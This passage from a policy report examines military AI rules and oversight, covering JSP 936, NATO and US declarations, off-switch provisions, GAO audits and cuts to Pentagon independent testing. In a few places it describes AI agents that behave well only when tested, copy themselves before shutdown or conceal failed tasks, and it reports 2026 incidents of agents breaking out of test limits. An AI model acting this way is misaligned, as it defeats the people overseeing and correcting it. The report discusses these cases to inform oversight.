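Britain's main rule is JSP 936, the November 2024 directive on dependable AI. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers all of the Ministry of Defence's AI, including planning software. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. This design is better for general-purpose models, because the approval rules apply whether or not a model counts as a weapon. The policy behind JSP 936 also rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", though that phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American one. JSP 936 is internal policy that binds the ministry's staff, and ministers can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament.

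NATO adopted an AI strategy with six principles of responsible use in 2021 and revised it in 2024. Its Data and AI Review Board, a group of experts from member states, has worked on a standard for certifying that AI follows the principles. The board can advise allies but cannot stop them from using a system, because members keep control of their own forces.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration has no legal force and no inspectors. An early draft included a call for states to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, but the final version did not. About 60 states, not including China, endorsed similar wording in the "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In November 2024, President Biden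 and President Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Declarations can still be useful, because an ally can quote one at a government that breaks it. But the states with the most to lose from a binding rule have avoided one. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, lists ten countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, that have resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons in talks since 2014.

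### Is an off switch enough?

The rules differ a good deal in force, but they are similar in what they ask.

| Rule | Human judgement over force | A system that does something unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate levels of judgement | Testers analyse unexpected "emergent" behaviour, and operators can deactivate functions |
| 2020 ethical principles | Appropriate judgement and care | People can detect unintended consequences and switch the system off |
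| NSPM-11 | The chain of command stays accountable | AI must be steerable and controllable |
| JSP 936 | Humans stay responsible | Teams manage safety and reliability throughout the system's life |
| NATO's principles | Humans stay responsible | People can detect unintended consequences and switch the system off |
| 2023 political declaration | A responsible human chain of command | People can detect unintended consequences and switch the system off |

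Nearly all the rules address loss of control in the sense that they deal with a machine that misbehaves, and most rely on switching it off. That works well for a drone that starts circling the wrong village, since the fault is visible and the drone can't resist being shut down. It is less useful against an AI agent that behaves well only when tested, or that has copied itself to other computers before anyone shuts it down. Only the directive's demand for an analysis of emergent behaviour and the memorandum's demand for steerability come close to addressing what a system would do unobserved. The directive's demand applies only to weapons, and no test for steerability had been published when Trump signed the memorandum.

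Someone must have the authority to use an off switch, even one that works. An operator can deactivate the Army's drone, the operator's commander can ground the whole fleet, and any of three senior officials could have refused to approve the drone. It is less clear who has the authority to stop a planning model that thousands of staff rely on.

The company that made a model may be the first to learn of a fault, but NSPM-11 is meant to stop it from acting alone. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or materially change it without the government's approval. The reason is sound, since an enemy who broke into a supplier's network could otherwise switch off an army's software during a battle. But the clause, if it works as intended, would also prevent a supplier's engineers from simply shutting down a model they discovered was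 concealing failed tasks from users. They would have to find a government official who understands the warning and has the power to act on it. NSPM-11 does not name that official or set a deadline for a decision. The Senate is considering a bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, which might at least establish where such a warning should go.

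## Who checks that the rules are followed?

A rule that people must be able to switch off a misbehaving AI system is only useful if someone checks that they can. At the Pentagon, testers, auditors and Congress share that work, and in 2026 all of them had trouble keeping up. The independent testing office had lost most of its civilian posts, and auditors found that the department had not finished 29 of the 64 steps in its own plan for responsible AI. An official who calls a system safe may therefore have little evidence, although none of this proves that any system in use is unsafe.

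### Testing, audit and legislative oversight

Suppose the Army buys software that spots enemy vehicles in drone video. Testers find out whether it works, for instance by running it on footage of decoys and farm machinery. Auditors check whether the programme's managers did what the rules required, such as naming someone to monitor the software's accuracy after delivery. Legislators decide whether the Army should have the software, what to spend on it and which uses to forbid.

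A good result from one check is weak evidence about the others. An auditor who found every form complete could still miss that the software mistakes tractors for tanks, and a tester who measured the software's accuracy correctly would have no reason to ask who will monitor it next year.

| Check | Who does it | What they can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers, the armed forces' own testers, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Report it to the officials who decide on fielding, and to Congress |
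| Audit | GAO, which works for Congress, and the Pentagon's inspector general | Publish it and recommend a remedy |
| Legislative oversight | Committees of Congress | Summon officials, withhold money or change the law |

### How testers approach a missile

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is easiest to explain with an ordinary weapon. Suppose the Army wants a shoulder-fired missile that hits a moving tank at two kilometres at least 90 per cent of the time. To verify it, engineers check that the motor, seeker and fuse match the design. To validate it, they check whether a missile built to that design does what soldiers need, which might include letting a tired soldier in gloves fire it within 15 seconds. Testing provides the measurements, and evaluation means judging whether they are good enough.

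In the later, operational tests, ordinary troops fire the missile in rain and smoke while another team tries to defeat it. If its true hit rate were below 90 per cent, the chance of 29 hits in a row would be less than 5 per cent (0.9²⁹ is about 0.047), so such a run would be good evidence that the missile meets the requirement. The result also stays useful for years, because the factory keeps making nearly the same missile and soldiers keep firing it at tanks.

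### Why a general-purpose model is harder to test

By the same arithmetic, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a single breach to show that an AI agent stays within its permissions 99.9 per cent of the time. They can easily do that many runs in software, but 3,000 runs of ordering spare parts would show very little about how the same agent behaves when someone asks it to search an intelligence database, and testers can't list in advance everything else people might ask of it.

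The model changes, sometimes within months, and test results for the old version may not apply to the new one. Testers can run a fixed set of tasks overnight on each new version, which should catch many cases where an update breaks something that used to work. But the tasks can only catch failures that somebody thought to test for. If they become widely known, they may also end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability.

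HS Today's *'Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions' Needed for DoD Acquisitions* quotes GAO explaining in 2022 how AI differs from ordinary software. A first useful version may take longer because it requires data, training and testing. Once the system is in use, someone has to monitor it continuously in case new data make it perform worse. GAO was describing systems that keep learning in the field. Commercial language models mostly change when the supplier releases a new version, so the people monitoring them have to watch for sudden changes as well as slow decline.

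Testers may also lack information and tools. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force office told GAO it had too little information about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models, and that a Marine Corps office said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. If testers don't know what data a model was trained on, they can't tell whether it included their test questions. If the tools work only on unclassified networks, the Marines can't use them where a mistake might do the most damage.

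One partial solution is to test the limits around a model as well as the model itself. For example, engineers can verify that the account an agent uses has no permission to delete records. The result still holds when the supplier replaces the model, so this is probably the most durable kind of test available for general-purpose AI. Such tests don't help if the agent finds a flaw in the limits, or if the harm comes through something the agent is allowed to do, such as recommending a target.

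### GAO's review of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 GAO published the most detailed outside review so far of how the Pentagon follows its own guidance on AI. A Senate committee had asked for it in 2024. GAO checked what officials were doing against the six Responsible AI tenets of 2021 and a 2022 plan that divided the work into 64 "lines of effort".

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and three agencies that deal with military intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction. Each answered questions about one AI project, such as automatic target recognition or an AI agent. The department knew of 378 AI projects in February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real total was higher, so the ten were less than 3 per cent of the whole. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10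 Pentagon AI Use Cases* and Military Times give these answers:

| Question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Had they taken any step to apply the governance tenet? | All ten had |
| Did their guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | Nine said yes |
| Did it set up oversight activities, or begin to? | Seven said yes |
| Had they identified risks in operational use? | Six had and four had not |
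| Did the project's requirements align with the tenets? | Four said no |
| Would someone monitor the system continuously after deployment? | Seven said yes and three did not know |
| Would sharing tools and good practice help? | Six said yes |

The four projects whose requirements did not align with the tenets attracted the most attention. KJZZ reports that the requirements weren't "aligned", which could suggest that they conflicted with the tenets. EconoTimes reports that no requirement matched them, which sounds more like an omission. A requirement is a formal statement of what a product must do, such as recognising 95 per cent of trucks in daylight. One that reflected the tenets might say that the software must record every identification so that someone can check it later. Without that requirement, a conscientious engineer might still build the feature, but testers measure a system against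 its requirements, so they would have no formal reason to fail a version that lacked it.

The three officials who didn't know about monitoring did not rule it out. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, when such decisions may be a long way off. Even so, the best time to decide is early, because a system that keeps no record of its outputs is hard to monitor, and adding record-keeping after delivery usually costs more.

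The four offices that had identified no operational risks are also hard to assess. Their projects may be harmless, or the offices may not have looked for risks, so an office that reports several could well be safer.

Czyz pointed out that most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps, and that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. GAO also cautions against using ten projects to judge how common these problems are across the department.

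The timing also limits the findings. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, closing on the day the CDAO stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary. Respondents therefore answered before GenAI.mil existed and before Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". GAO updated its project descriptions to March 2026, but the survey answers are best read as a baseline from before the push for speed and can't show its effects.

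### The plan, the council and the three staff

GAO's more recent figures for the CDAO itself, taken from the office's records, show that 29 of the 64 lines of effort (45 per cent) were incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after the plan came out. That count treats every task as equal, but one of the first that officials completed, naming or hiring a Responsible AI lead in each part of the department, was surely easier than working out how to test a new kind of model. The plan also dates from June 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared, so even a department that had finished all 64 tasks might not be ready for AI agents.

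The Responsible AI Working Council, where officials from across the department are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks. So the staff were still working on the subject, but there were too few of them to write the guidance and also help people follow it.

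Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that, during the gap, they ran into problems the council could have eased. Bot Mutiny reports that the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan and the Air Force struggled to learn what others were doing while it built its own oversight system. The council still had no charter when GAO published its report, so no document specifies who must attend its meetings or how often. GAO warned that the council could lapse again.

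A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. The 2022 plan leaves most of the work to the armed forces and agencies, so the division was never expected to review all 378 known projects itself. But the forces and agencies still need someone to answer their questions.

According to CDAO officials, the division exists to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, while streamlining policy barriers. Testing helps adoption when a good result persuades a doubtful commander to use a good system. But when a system tests badly, the two aims conflict, because the people who report the result are also supposed to help bring the system into service.

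GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. It also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on AI responsibilities and on identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon agreed with the two new recommendations by email but did not tell NPR when it would carry them out. It had not carried them out by 22 October, but eight days is too short a time to conclude much from that.

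The department's agreement may also mean less than it seems, because the standard has changed. GAO noted that under the January strategy, Responsible AI includes using models free of supplier rules that might limit lawful military uses. The department could therefore do what GAO recommended by filling all seven empty posts and having the new staff look for such rules in contracts, without testing any more AI.

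### What the inspector general found in 2024

In a November 2024 evaluation of how the CDAO governs AI, the Pentagon's inspector general found that two basic documents were overdue: the plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy and the CDAO's charter. The deputy secretary had wanted the charter by 1 June 2022, but two years later it was still a draft, as was an instruction on how to apply it.

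Officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination the charter needed and a staff shortage in the office that publishes policy. Staff at the CDAO and in the chief information officer's department told the evaluators that the lack of policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's responsibilities.

The evaluators had also planned to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI products. They dropped that part to concentrate on strategy and policy, and said they would consider a separate evaluation later. Their report therefore contains no evidence on whether any of the office's AI worked.

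The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it produced an approved plan in time for the inspector general to close the first recommendation. The charter came out the same month, but the matching guidance for the rest of the department was still unfinished in August 2026.

### What happens after an audit

When auditors close a recommendation, that may show only that a document exists. In 2022 GAO recommended that the Pentagon improve its AI strategy, and it marked the recommendation as implemented after the CDAO published a new strategy in November 2023. The inspector general found that in June 2024 the plan for carrying out the new strategy was still a draft.

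Many recommendations stay open for years. Legis1 reports that in July 2026 the department had 1,567 open GAO recommendations, including 53 priority recommendations, down from 79 a year earlier. Of the 33 that left the priority list, the department had implemented 17, and GAO had removed the priority label from the other 16. GAO also added seven new priorities.

Auditors also depend on the department for information. In August 2025 the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) recommended that officials and GAO agree on procedures for requests that involve highly sensitive material. AI used for targeting or cyber operations is likely to involve such material, so slow responses to these requests would leave auditors knowing less about those systems than about less important ones.

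GAO is also shrinking. Its acting head told Congress in 2026 that more than 120 employees had left in a first round of early retirements and buyouts and about 45 more had applied to leave, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*. The acting head also said new audits might take longer to start. Losses were especially heavy in the information technology group, but much of that group's work seems to be running GAO's own computers, so they aren't direct evidence that GAO has fewer people who can audit AI.

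In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), senior officers responsible for AI in the UK Ministry of Defence describe their own progress. Their account is useful to outsiders, but it can't replace an audit because the officers are in charge of the policy they describe.

### The cuts to independent testing

DOT&E is the Pentagon office that independently assesses whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year and said the change would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. GAO examined the effects between January and June 2026, and Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes GAO's findings.

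The office had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for several years. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended. In some cases DOT&E decided that its oversight was no longer necessary, and a much smaller staff has an obvious reason to decide that more often.

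The gap is widest for programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route that lets the armed forces skip many of the usual steps when putting prototypes and early versions into use. These programmes fall outside DOT&E's formal mandate, and in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. DOT&E staff warned GAO that the armed forces could use fast routes to avoid the operational and live-fire tests that the law requires for other weapons.

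An autonomous drone on that route would still need realistic tests under Directive 3000.09. But the Army might run them itself, and the senior officials who approve the drone would then have no independent tester to tell them if the tests were too easy.

The remaining DOT&E staff cover more programmes, often outside their own fields, and they told GAO that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. The office also closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. The cyber unit may be the more useful one for testing AI agents. The office has also lost seniority, which matters when a tester has to tell a general that his programme isn't ready. Its deputy directors used to have roughly the standing of a two-star general, and more junior staff took over their duties on top of their existing jobs.

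GAO identified a risk that faulty weapons could reach troops, but no confirmed case. That is only mildly reassuring, because the people who would have documented such a case left, and GAO itself referred to "undocumented shortfalls". Its totals cover weapons of every kind, so they don't show how many AI systems lost an independent tester.

### The case for fielding weapons sooner

Hegseth argued for speed at the National War College in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the department buys something flawed, and operational risk is the chance that troops have to fight without something they need. An office that judges only the product will tend to count the acquisition risk and overlook the operational risk.

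Suppose that ten drones a month attack a base, and the Army has a jammer that stops 70 per cent of them. With two more years of work, it would stop 95 per cent. Fielding the jammer now would stop about 168 of the 240 drones that arrive in those two years, while waiting would stop none. The soldiers on that base would not welcome a delay for more testing, and their reports from using the jammer might help engineers find the remaining faults sooner.

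Hegseth has also complained that the department works in "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Federal News Network quotes Andrew Mapes of the CDAO as saying that bringing the department's innovation offices together under one technology chief had let them "move much more quickly". GAO does not dispute the aim of moving faster, and it recommends Responsible AI partly because people adopt a system faster when they trust it. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should be the same thing.

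The jammer is a favourable example, though, because everybody on the base knows when it fails and a drone gets through. Each failure is also limited to one drone. A planning model that leaves out the same consideration every time could mislead a hundred headquarters before anyone noticed, and soldiers in the field could not report a fault they hadn't seen.

The trade-off Hegseth describes also depends on what happens after delivery. A department that tests systems less beforehand must monitor them more closely afterwards or accept more risk of both kinds. Advocates of speed should therefore be more concerned than anyone else that the three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

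### What Congress can learn in time

GAO's review of responsible AI ran from September 2024 to October 2026. A supplier releasing a new version of its model every three months would have produced about eight in that time. Auditors working at this pace can still find weak institutions, such as a council with no charter, because institutions change slowly. But they can't warn legislators about a particular model while the armed forces are still using it.

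Congress can ask the department directly, but it doesn't always get an answer. Legislators wanted DOT&E to report on the effects of its reorganisation within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times. GAO made no formal recommendations about the cuts, but suggested that legislators consider writing the fast route into DOT&E's legal mandate and restoring the rank of its deputies.

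Members of both parties have raised concerns. In May 2025 Don Bacon, a Republican in the House, said the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". On 21 September 2026 three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that officials seemed to have put faster adoption ahead of effective governance. Senators in the minority can embarrass a department with a letter, but they can't order a hearing or a subpoena by themselves.

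### A framework for assessing models

Congress has also ordered a check on the models themselves. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to form a team from several offices, led by the CDAO, by 1 June 2026. The team has until June 2027 to produce a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses or is considering. The department must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028.

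Without a common framework, the Navy and the Air Force might each test the same commercial model in their own way. Neither could then easily use the other's results, and the supplier could quote whichever set was more flattering. A common framework would fix this and give testers a firmer standard than the tenets.

The timetable is slow compared with the technology, and a system that passes in January 2028 could be running a different model by March. The team's most important decision may therefore be which changes require a new assessment. Testers would never catch up if every update required one, but if only a change of supplier did, most assessments would soon describe software no longer in use. A sensible compromise would be to rerun a short set of tests on every version and repeat the full assessment when a model gains new permissions or its performance changes noticeably.

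A further reason for caution is that the CDAO, which leads this team, had three people in its Responsible AI Division and no plan to hire more. Setting a legal deadline for the framework can't supply people who know how to test a model for behaviour it hides.

### After the agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from more than one company broke out of the limits set for their tests and attacked real computer systems. GAO's two reviews can't show whether this changed how the Pentagon checks its own AI, because the survey of ten projects closed almost a year before the incidents and the audit of DOT&E ended in June.

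The three senators said in their September letter that "recent events" had increased their concern. The passage that Military Times quotes does not identify those events, and the phrase could equally refer to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic or to the incidents.

New test methods would not show whether the Pentagon had responded to the incidents either. Trump's June memorandum, signed before the incidents, had already given the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until early October to submit standard ways of testing AI, so a steerability test that appeared that autumn might have been planned anyway. An order to re-examine agents that the Pentagon had already approved would be much better evidence of a response, especially if it required testers to try to make those agents break out.
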